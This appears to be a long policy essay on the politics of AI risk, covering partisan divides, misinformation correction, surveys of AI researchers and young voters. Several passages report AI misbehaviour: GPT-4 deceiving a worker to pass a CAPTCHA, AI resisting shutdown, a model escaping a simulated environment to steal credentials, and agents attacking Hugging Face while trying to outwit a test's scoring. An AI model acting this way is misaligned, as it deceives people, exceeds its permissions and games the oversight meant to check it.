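A simple model shows how quickly this can divide people. Suppose a share $s$ of voters in both parties supports a rule. Then Democratic leaders endorse it, Republican leaders oppose it, and a share $c$ of each party's voters adopts the leaders' position. Support becomes

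$$S_D = (1-c)\,s + c, \qquad S_R = (1-c)\,s$$

If Democratic leaders support a rule and Republican leaders oppose it, the gap between the parties equals $c$, the share of voters who follow their leaders, whatever support was at the start. Suppose 65% of voters in both parties support testing AI systems and 30% follow their leaders. Support then rises to 75.5% among Democrats and falls to 45.5% among Republicans. If the parties are the same size, a national poll would still show 60.5% support, a drop of less than 5 points. But a Republican senator would have a reason to vote against the rule, because fewer than half of Republican voters would support it.

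The politics of climate change in the United States roughly followed this course. In 2008 both main presidential candidates, John McCain and Barack Obama, supported limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but within a few years most Republican leaders opposed them. Walter and colleagues cite the sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap, who traced a growing party divide in public views of global warming between 2001 and 2010. Leaders don't cause all of such a divide, since they also respond to their voters and donors.

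In the Annenberg surveys, political ideology explained 31% of the variation in how people rated climate scientists, but only 2% of the variation in how they rated AI scientists in 2025. People who followed Fox News more rated climate scientists lower, even after the researchers accounted for ideology, but showed no clear difference in how they rated AI scientists in 2025. Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

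*The Strange New Politics of Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Republicans trusted science more than Democrats did until about the turn of the century. The share of Republicans who express confidence in scientists fell during the pandemic and is now 22 percentage points lower than the share of Democrats. Trust in AI researchers could also split along party lines if voters come to see them as allies of one party.

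#### Signs of a divide over AI

Democrats and Republicans agree that AI is risky but differ more on what to do about it. The data-centre figures below come from the August 2026 survey on local opposition.

| Survey | Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | AI is very or extremely risky for society | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
| Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | Support federal funding for AI research | 54% | 45% | 10 points |
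| Data-centre survey, August 2026 | Oppose data centres in their community | 76% | 52% | 24 points |
| AP-NORC poll, October 2026 | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 points |

The two large gaps are on subjects where Donald Trump has taken a side. He has promoted data centres, and the Los Angeles Times reports that he has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. We would expect such gaps if voters were starting to take cues from their parties. The surveys with large gaps are also the most recent, so opinion on AI as a whole could have become more partisan in 2026. But the September CBS News poll found that views of AI didn't closely follow partisanship.

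Different priorities, as well as party cues, could explain the gaps. Republicans put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and competition with China, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Democrats put more weight on the environment. Those priorities could lead them to different views of data centres even if Trump had never mentioned the subject. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling a random half of Republican respondents about Trump's position before asking for theirs.

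Trump's influence on this issue looks limited so far. About half of Republicans still think AI is developing too fast, and most opposed a data centre near them. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Republican officials supported AI regulation less than Democratic officials did in 2022 and 2023, with some sign that the gap was narrowing. These findings predate the super PACs and the 2026 campaign, so they reflect the parties' earlier positions better than their current ones.

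Safety groups have tried to avoid a partisan divide by recruiting supporters from the left and the right. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) announces a statement against superintelligence organised by the Future of Life Institute, Hardin's employer. The statement's signatories include Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. A conservative who distrusts university scientists might listen to Beck.

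A mixed list could also backfire, because it gives almost every reader someone to dislike. A liberal who sees Bannon's name may become suspicious of a proposal she would otherwise have supported. Researchers could test this by showing randomly assigned groups the same statement with only the conservative names, only the liberal names, both or none. Without such a test, a list of signatories shows that a cause has allies in both parties, but not that voters in those parties will support it.

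## Correcting false beliefs about AI risk

A trusted speaker can also point out factual mistakes. Some opposition to AI safety regulation, and some support for it, rests on mistakes that anyone could check. But people also disagree about what AI will do in the future and which risks are worth taking, and fact-checking can't settle those questions.

### Which claims can evidence correct?

Misinformation is a factual claim that the best available evidence shows to be false. It differs from a disputed forecast, where informed people disagree about the future, and from a value judgement about what people should accept. The claims below come from both sides of the debate.

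| Claim | Kind of claim | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| No serious expert is worried | False factual claim | Refute it with named experts |
| AI cannot deceive people | False factual claim | Refute it with recorded cases |
| AI researchers all want safety research to have higher priority | False factual claim | Show that about 70% do |
| A data centre uses 1,000 times as much water as the local population | Factual claim, false in a case from Chile | Check permits, meters and units |
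| Extinction is certain | Disputed forecast | Show that few experts are certain |
| A 1% risk of extinction is too high | Value judgement | Inform it, but not settle it |

One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that no serious expert is worried about AI. Paul Christiano helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". Showing that most experts are worried is much harder because it requires a representative survey.

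Recorded cases also disprove the claim that AI cannot deceive people. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 describes a test in which the model told a human worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker then solved a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Campaigners shouldn't claim this shows that the model wanted to deceive anyone, because a system can lead someone to believe something false without wanting to, and whether AI systems want anything is still in dispute.

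The Chilean case comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025). Hao wrote that a data centre planned near Santiago could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's 88,000 residents. The writer Andy Masley pointed out that the comparison mixed up litres and cubic metres, which differ by a factor of 1,000, and Hao acknowledged the error.

Other water figures are harder to correct because they measure different things. In 2024 the Washington Post, working with researchers in California, estimated that GPT-4 used 519 millilitres of water to write a 100-word email. Google reported in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.26 millilitres, about 2,000 times less. The two figures cover different models and tasks, and Google left out the water that power plants use to generate the electricity. Neither figure is misinformation, but a campaigner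 who quotes one without saying what it covers will probably mislead people.

Some of the best-known pessimists don't claim that extinction is certain. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares calling it "the most likely outcome". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Her objection is strong against a prediction with no date and no steps, but it applies equally to a confident prediction that AI will stay safe. Researchers can test some of the steps in an extinction scenario. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a deadly virus, because the process fails if one part is out of place. Experiments could measure how much AI helps with each part, but not the probability of extinction.

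### What people get wrong

Bryson Gillette tested Americans' knowledge of AI by asking 16 questions about what current systems can do. Many people knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly. Just under half knew that it could deceive humans, and fewer knew that it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

The firm found that people who answered more questions correctly were more worried about superintelligence and wanted stricter control of it.

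| | High (12–16 correct) | Moderate (8–11) | Low (0–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sample | 24% | 61% | 15% |
| Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superintelligence | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| Never develop superintelligence, or only after confirming it is safe | 72% | 64% | 49% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 91% | 83% | 68% |

These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about AI makes them favour regulation. The last row shows that low scorers were also less impressed by AI's benefits. People who rush through a survey will get more facts wrong and may also be less likely to agree with any argument, so part of the pattern could reflect attention instead of knowledge. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since the gap between high and low scorers was larger on extinction (31 points) than on curing diseases (23 points).

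The test may also have given worried people an advantage. Someone who suspects the worst of AI will correctly guess that it can deceive people and resist shutdown, even if she has never read about either. The answer key also treats AI's inability to feel genuine emotions as a fact, although philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have feelings. One disputed item out of 16 won't change the overall results much, but it could move people from one group to another.

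Self-reported knowledge of AI relates to people's views differently than tested knowledge does. Among people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge, 46% supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of both daily users and people who scored low on the knowledge test. Some self-described experts may overrate themselves, while others may know a great deal and expect to benefit from AI. A better test would give half of the low scorers the correct answers and then ask everyone about regulation again.

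### Baum's early warning

The case for countering false claims about superintelligence predates ChatGPT. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (Baum, 2018) drew on research about climate change, health and education because nobody had studied the problem for AI. In a companion paper earlier that year, Baum had warned that AI companies might copy the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s worked to make the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. He thought the tactic could work even better for AI, because many of the people who best understand the technology have an interest in avoiding restrictions on it, and because nobody can study superintelligence directly before it exists.

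Baum saw only hints of such a campaign in 2018. Industry money has since paid for election advertising on AI regulation, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly warned about the danger. Baum also suggested that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. His theory is hard to test because it fits both companies that deny the risk and companies that emphasise it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* makes the reverse accusation, that warnings about superintelligence themselves serve political purposes and that governments have focused on speculative future systems.

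Baum preferred preventing false beliefs to correcting them, because false beliefs persist after correction. In early experiments, people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and later learned there had been no such chemicals. They remembered the correction but still blamed the chemicals when explaining the fire.

One of his proposals was that people who spread false claims should face consequences. He cited an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who sent letters to randomly chosen US state legislators warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Legislators who got the letters were significantly less likely to make false statements, although fact-checkers caught very few legislators in either group.

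Baum's clearest example of a false claim came from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2018 that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Baum had found 45 such projects. Baum's definition of misinformation also covers claims that people only later discover to be false. By this definition, one side of every open factual dispute about superintelligence is spreading misinformation, even though nobody knows which.

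### Does correction work?

Research on other subjects suggests that corrections change factual beliefs quite reliably. *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (Porter and Wood, 2021) reports 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain. Some participants saw a false claim, some saw the claim followed by a fact-check, and a control group saw neither. The fact-checks reduced false belief by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

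Baum had also warned of a "backfire effect", in which denying a claim makes people believe it more. Later research gives much less reason to worry. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found no backfire on any. Campaigners can say that a claim is false, but they should also say what is true.

Corrections seem to work best straight after the false claim. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed people true and false headlines, with labels that appeared before, during or after each one. A week later, labels shown afterwards had reduced mistakes by 25%, compared with 9% for labels shown alongside the headline and 6% for labels shown beforehand. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017), a review of experiments, found that detailed corrections were associated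 with larger reductions in false belief than simple denials were, although some of the false belief usually remained.

But correcting a false belief may not change anyone's politics. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter and colleagues corrected false statements Donald Trump made during the 2016 campaign. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him just as much. Similarly, someone who learns that AI can deceive people may still oppose regulating it.

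#### Warning people in advance

Inoculation means warning people about a misleading argument, and showing how it misleads, before they encounter it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Some then read that 97% do, and some saw a real petition that claimed thousands of scientists disagreed.

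The 97% message alone raised people's estimates by about 20 points. When people also saw the petition, the gain disappeared. A short warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved 6.5 points of the gain. A longer warning, which explained that some of the petition's signatures were fake and that few signatories were climate scientists, preserved 13 points.

The evidence is stronger for inoculating people against a particular claim than for making them better at spotting false claims in general. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022, *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*) showed YouTube users short videos about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. When tested within a day, viewers were about 5% better at recognising the techniques than people who hadn't seen the videos. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023)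 reanalysed studies of inoculation games and found that they mostly made people more suspicious of all news, true or false. That would be a problem for safety groups, because true reports about AI can sound like science fiction.

#### Reporting what experts agree on

The largest test of a consensus message on climate is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers randomly assigned 10,527 people to read about scientific agreement or to a control group. The message made people's estimates of that agreement more accurate by 0.47 standard deviations. Its effects on belief in climate change and worry about it were about 0.1 standard deviations or less, and it had no direct effect on support for public action.

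So even when a profession is nearly unanimous, telling people about the agreement has only a small effect on what else they believe and what they want. A message about AI researchers, who are far from unanimous, probably won't have a larger effect.

### What do AI researchers agree on?

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI, ran the latest large survey of AI researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the results. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

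The median respondent put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10%, and the average answer was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that the 25th percentile was 1% and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

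That is a slight overstatement. If the lowest quarter of answers ends at 1%, about three in four respondents gave a chance of 1% or more. 72% wanted more or much more AI safety research. Respondents disagreed about the pace of development, with 34% preferring it faster, 34% slower and 29% unchanged. Advocates can therefore cite the survey in support of safety research, but not as evidence that researchers agree on a pause.

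#### How far to trust the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 edition of the survey. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics also stayed away, the results would overstate concern.

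AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitations didn't mention risk, and that 95% of people who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey. That year, respondents who had thought little about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This makes it unlikely that people already very worried about AI produced the result, but these figures don't show what the people who never replied think.

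A simple calculation shows how much they matter. Let $r$ be the response rate, $p$ the share of respondents who put the risk at 10% or more, and $q$ the same share among people who didn't respond. The share among everyone invited is

$$s = rp + (1-r)q$$

With a response rate $r$ of 10% and a share $p$ of 51% among respondents, the overall share is 51% if non-respondents think like respondents. It falls to about 32% if only 30% of non-respondents put the risk that high, and to 5%, or roughly a thousand researchers, if none of them do. Whatever the non-respondents think, the survey therefore refutes the claim that no expert is worried, but it supports "half of AI researchers" only as a description of those who answered.

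Wording also affects the answers. Respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but didn't expect all occupations to be automatable until 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap in the 2023 survey and warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential.

Portfolio reports that in another survey, only 3% of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk as their main concern. Both results can be right, because a researcher can see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fraud or bias from day to day. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* covers a newer survey by the news site Cybernews, in which nearly four in ten of 103 researchers wanted the most advanced AI developed more slowly. With so few respondents,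 the margin of error is nearly 10 points, even before accounting for any bias in who answered.

#### A message that fits the evidence

The message that experts agree AI will probably kill everyone would be false. An accurate one has to state something narrower:

In a December 2024 survey of about 1,500 AI researchers, 72% wanted more research on AI safety. About three in four saw at least a 1% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or a similar disaster, and half saw at least a 10% chance. The researchers were divided on whether AI development should slow down.

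A longer version should add that only one in ten people invited took part. Without its last sentence, the message would be more useful to a campaign for a pause, but many readers would wrongly assume that researchers supported one.

This message might not make people more worried. The 97% climate figure raises people's estimates of scientific agreement because most people underestimate it, but some people may overestimate how alarmed AI experts are. A September 2026 poll for Politico found that 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Telling these people what researchers think could reduce their worry, and an honest campaign would have to accept that. An experiment could ask everyone in a sample what they think researchers believe, then show the message to a random half.

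Facts about AI also go out of date faster than facts about the climate. Someone who learned in 2022 that chatbots couldn't solve hard mathematics problems would be wrong to believe it now. Campaigners therefore need to date their corrections about what AI can do, and check them again before reusing them.

### How should journalists report AI risk?

Journalists often correct a one-sided story by quoting someone from the other side. Baum warns that this can mislead readers when the evidence clearly favours one side, as it did on smoking and cancer. Koehler (2016) found experimentally that quoting one expert on each side made it harder for people to tell whether experts broadly agreed or were divided, even when people could see how many experts took each position.

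Whether presenting both sides creates false balance depends on the claim. AI systems have deceived people, so a story about whether this has happened doesn't need an expert to deny it. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction range widely, and a story on that subject should include more than one view. Baum suggests that journalists look for debates over open questions, such as what governments should regulate, which would still give them two sides to report.

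Press coverage can also overstate agreement among researchers. In a TIME profile of Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, Pillay (2024) wrote that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research". But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 69% of the researchers surveyed thought society should give it higher priority, up from 49% in 2016.

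#### Estimates that don't match

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone, the press published many personal estimates of the risk. Several of them measure different things. The table takes its individual estimates from Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* and *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The expert panel's comes from NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

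| Who | What happens | By when | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or similarly severe loss of power | No date | None | 10% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | None stated | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Extinction | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |
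| MIT AI Risk Initiative panel | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years | No further safeguards | 10% |

The three figures around 10% don't show agreement, because they aren't all for the same outcome. A disaster that costs $100 billion would be terrible but would leave nearly everyone alive. Williams's 70% estimate assumes that governments and companies do nothing, so it isn't his estimate of the actual risk.

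Small changes of wording can matter just as much. The article summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) credits "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" with estimating a risk above 10% "this decade". The article itself attributes that estimate to Hubinger alone, and he was talking about the next ten years. If a risk $p$ were spread evenly over $T$ years, the risk over the first $t$ years would be

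$$p_t = 1-(1-p)^{t/T}$$

A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years comes to about 4% between September 2026 and the end of 2030. That figure would be lower if the danger grows as AI improves, and Hubinger said the risk from current models is low.

Changes over time can mislead too. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the average rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can make the median jump from 5% to 10%.

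Interviews with insiders need similar care. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, released interviews with 12 current and former AI lab employees in 2026. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative. The interviews are good evidence of what those 12 people think, but a journalist who wants to describe the profession's views should use a survey.

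#### What a test did and did not show

A report on a laboratory test should say what the researchers told the system to do, which safeguards they switched off, whether the system's targets were real, and how often the behaviour occurred. Without those details, readers can't tell a common failure from one that researchers worked hard to produce.

Financial Express does part of this well. It explains that Hubinger's estimate is personal and not Anthropic's official view. It also describes an experiment in which a model broke out of a simulated environment and stole credentials, and points out that this doesn't show current AI can escape into the real world. That is correct about the experiment, but a reader could conclude that nothing similar had happened outside a simulation. In fact, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a real company, two months earlier.

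Coverage of the Hugging Face attack could easily mislead readers without saying anything false. According to SMARTmania, the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them and to outwit it. A headline about AI turning on humanity would leave out that aim, and a story that called the episode "only a test" would leave out that the attack had a victim.

### Is misinformation worth the effort?

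The Cato Institute argues that people overstate how common and influential online misinformation is. It says false content is a relatively small share of what people see and mostly reaches those already inclined to believe it. Research supports much of this. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up about 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. In Porter and Wood's experiments, the false claims raised false belief by less than 0.07 points, about an eighth of the amount by which the fact-checks reduced it.

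The best reply is that misleading stories with no outright falsehood are the greater danger. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced Americans' willingness to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points. Unflagged posts that cast doubt on the vaccines reduced it by 2.3 points, mainly because far more people saw them. Many of these unflagged posts came from mainstream outlets, including a true story about a doctor who died after his vaccination.

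If AI is similar, groups that only look for false claims will miss most of what misleads people. They would do more good by helping reporters describe tests and forecasts accurately, and by checking their own videos for alarming details that lack context. But Cato's objection still has some merit, because most Americans already support safety rules, and mistakes about AI's abilities don't seem to be what stops them from voting on the issue.

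#### When advocates call disagreement misinformation

Safety groups may also use the word "misinformation" against people who simply disagree with them. Facebook made a similar mistake with claims that COVID-19 was man-made. It began removing them in February 2021, then stopped in May because the virus's origin was still under investigation. People who had raised the possibility in good faith had reason to feel silenced.

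Baum's wide definition and his interest in motives both make this more likely. He suggests spreading the message that Pinker is "unenlightened about AI", and he repeats another writer's theory that Pinker dismisses superintelligence because it threatens his belief in progress. Even if the theory is right, it doesn't show whether Pinker's claims are true. Pinker's supporters could equally say that people who work on catastrophic risk need the risk to be real.

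Safety groups can guard against this by using the word only when they can name the evidence that contradicts a claim. Pinker's statement about AGI projects meets that standard, because anyone can look up the projects. His wider view that AI won't threaten humanity doesn't meet it, so his critics have to answer it with arguments. The groups should also correct exaggerations by their own allies, such as the claim that experts agree extinction is certain. University researchers, whom Americans say they trust most on AI safety, may be better placed to publish corrections than a group campaigning for a particular law.

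## Young people as an audience and as future voters

Someone who learns about AI risk at 16 could vote with it in mind for sixty years, which is one reason to start outreach with young people. But young people include teenagers who can't vote yet, university students, and adults up to 34 who may have worked for more than a decade. These groups have different experiences of AI, and their poll answers differ.

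### Are the young the most hostile to AI?

Abrams (2026) argues in *The kids are right about AI* that young people use AI the most and oppose it the most. The Bryson Gillette survey of autumn 2025 seems to contradict this, because respondents who wanted AI development to continue under current conditions tended to be younger.

Most youth polls leave out older people, so they can't show whether young people see AI differently. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) covers Gen Z, the generation born from about 1997. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,075 adults under 35 by the polling firm Generation Lab. Pew and Ipsos interview people of all ages, and *Young Adults' AI Job Anxiety Peaks, June 2026 Pew Survey* (Cross, 2026) gives Pew's latest figures for adults under 30.

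| Poll | Ages | Date | Result | Older people asked too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, US | 14–29 | Feb–March 2026 | 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited | No |
| Ipsos, 32 countries | Under 35 | March–April 2026 | 52% nervous, 56% excited | Yes |
| Pew, reported by Cross, US | 18–29 | June 2026 | 55% more concerned than excited | Yes |
| Generation Lab, reported by Talev, US | 18–34 | July–Aug 2026 | 71% at least as comfortable with AI as a year before | No |

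The polls conflict partly because they were taken at different times. In most countries in Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found that people over 50 were more likely than people under 35 to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap was large in Greece (59% against 18%) and small in the United States. A year later, a majority of Americans under 30 were mainly concerned for the first time. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) puts the figure for all Americans at about half. Young Americans therefore seem to have gone from slightly less worried than older Americans to at least as worried. Gallup found a similar change among Gen Z between 2025 and 2026, as the share who were excited about AI fell from 36% to 22% and the share who were angry rose from 22% to 31%. Bryson Gillette conducted its interviews partway through this shift.

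Young people are overrepresented in a group that "skews young", but the group can still include only a small minority of them. Suppose that 10% of adults want AI development to continue as it is, and that people under 35 are 30% of adults but 45% of this group. Then 15% of people under 35 hold this view, compared with 8% of older adults. Young people could also be more likely than older adults to oppose AI, even if they are more likely to be enthusiastic about it.

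The Ipsos figures fit this idea. People under 35 were the most nervous age group and also the most excited. Another page of the report calls younger people "less excited", but 56% of them were excited, compared with an average of 51% across all ages. They also have more experience of AI at work, where 40% said AI tools had saved them time in the past year, compared with 13% of people aged 50 to 74. They were also more likely to expect AI to replace their job.

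Age bands within Gen Z make a smaller difference. School pupils use AI more than Gen Z adults, with 56% using it at least weekly compared with 48%. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core* reports that people aged 14 to 21 are also less anxious about AI than those aged 22 and over. According to Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), 74% of pupils thought AI was likely to make learning harder, compared with 83% of Gen Z adults. A poll that starts at 18 leaves out 14- to 17-year-olds, who are in the less anxious group.

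#### Do heavy users dislike it?

The Gallup data don't support the idea, which Abrams's claim could suggest, that using AI turns young people against it. Many young people can use AI and many can dislike it without being the same people. Among Gen Z's daily users, 44% were excited about AI and 18% were angry, compared with 4% and 59% among those who never used it. Since 19% of Gen Z never use AI and 22% use it daily, more than a third of those who are angry must be non-users, and only about one in eight uses it daily.

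Even so, excitement among daily users fell 18 points in a year, while their anger and anxiety barely changed. They seem to be losing enthusiasm without becoming hostile, which could also help explain the Generation Lab result. The 71% includes people who were uncomfortable with AI a year earlier and still are.

### What young people worry about

Many young Americans worry about what AI will do to jobs. Cross reports that in June 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024. That was the steepest rise of any age group, but it only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. Among employed members of Gen Z, 48% told Gallup that the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% in 2025.

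The Harvard Youth Poll surveys Americans aged 18 to 29 twice a year. In 2025, 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, and 44% expected it to reduce opportunities while 14% expected it to create more (Harvard Institute of Politics, *Harvard Youth Poll*, 2025). A year later, 64% called AI replacing jobs a serious threat to their financial security (Harvard Gazette, *Disillusion runs deep among young Americans*). The questions differ, so this isn't clear evidence of a rise. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports that more young people named the cost of living (79%), the power of large corporations (68%) and trade wars (68%) as serious threats.

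In the Generation Lab poll, 3% said they had lost a job to AI and another 24% said they knew someone who had. Talev points out that research suggests far fewer losses. But even a small number of losses can mean that many people know someone who lost a job. If one worker in 200 had lost a job to AI and everyone knew 50 workers, about 22% of people would know at least one who had.

AI still carries little weight when young people vote. Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026) surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March 2026, including 2,008 aged 18 to 34. It showed them pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Respondents chose AI in only 24% of its pairings, compared with 84% for the cost of living. These figures are for voters of all ages, but AI wasn't among the issues that young voters chose much more often than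 everyone else did.

In the same poll, young voters, like voters in general, worried most about AI-generated misinformation and about people relying on AI instead of thinking for themselves. Voters under 35 put less emphasis than voters as a whole on superintelligence, sophisticated cyberattacks and the loss of blue-collar jobs, and were far more worried about AI's effect on the environment. A youth campaign about jobs or data centres would address what its audience already cares about, but it would face Leicht's objection that people with these worries may settle for laws that do nothing about severe risk.

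### Forty percent at Harvard, seventy percent nationally

One survey of students suggests an unusually large gap between students and voters on extinction risk from AI. *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi et al., 2024) received 326 replies in April 2024 and analyzed 273 of them. About 40% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a July 2023 YouGov survey of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the same statement (AI Policy Institute, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, 2023).

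The margin of error on the Harvard figure is about 6 points, so sampling error can't explain a 30-point gap. But the national figure is doubtful. Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,407 American adults about the same sentence about seven weeks before YouGov did, and estimated that 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Two polls of much the same public in the same summer therefore differed by 11 points on agreement. If Rethink Priorities was right, the gap with Harvard is only 19 points.

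The students could also choose "neutral", which tends to attract people who would otherwise mildly agree. In a UK government survey of several countries, agreement ranged from 56% in South Korea to 40% in Germany. The Harvard figure is low for America and level with Germany's.

Age probably explains some of the remaining difference. Rethink Priorities found that people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement, though it estimated that a majority of them still supported it. The rest may be due to who attends Harvard. Its students use AI heavily (almost 90% did in 2024) and expect good careers, although half worried that AI would harm their job prospects. The Harvard survey does not measure what young Americans in general think, and it was conducted before attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026.

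Students elsewhere can be much more positive. In a survey the same month of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, two of China's most selective, 80 percent thought AI would do more good than harm (Corvino and Li, 2024, in *Survey*). Young people's views seem to depend on their country at least as much as on their age.

Still, more than half of the Harvard students wanted the university to offer more classes on AI's future impact, so a campus course could attract students whom a campaign about extinction would not.

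### How many new voters by 2028 and 2032?

Even if outreach to children works perfectly, its effect on elections depends on how many of them reach voting age and turn out. CIRCLE, a centre at Tufts University that studies young voters, estimated that about 8 million citizens turned 18 between the 2022 and 2024 elections, or about 4 million a year. At that rate, about 8 million people who were under 18 in November 2026 will be able to vote in 2028, and about 24 million in 2032.

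The Census Bureau's survey after the 2024 election found that about 65% of adult citizens had voted, but only about 48% of those aged 18 to 24. If $n$ is the number of new adults, $N$ the number of adult citizens, and $t_n$ and $t$ the turnout of each, the newcomers' share of voters is

$$w = \frac{n\,t_n}{N\,t}$$

If a share $S_n$ of the newcomers and a share $S_o$ of all other voters support a rule, national support among voters is

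$$S = S_o + w\,(S_n - S_o)$$

The table assumes that turnout stays at its 2024 level and that the number of adult citizens grows by a million a year from about 236 million in 2024.

| | 2028 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| New adults since November 2026 | 8 million | 24 million |
| All adult citizens | 240 million | 244 million |
| New adults' share of adult citizens | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| New adults' share of voters | 2.5% | 7.3% |
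| Rise in national support if they favour a rule by 20 points more than others do | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Rise if outreach adds 6.7 points to their support | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |

The last row shows what would happen if a campaign reached every new voter and had the same effect as the pessimistic text in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, without ever fading. Even then, national support would move by half a point in 2032. To lift it from 49% to 50% that year, support for the rule would have to be 14 points higher among new voters than among everyone else. In 2028, it would have to be 41 points higher, at 90%.

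Getting new adults to vote could matter as much as persuading them. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else in 2032, their 20-point lead would add 2.0 points to national support instead of 1.5. That half-point gain equals the effect of outreach in the last row.

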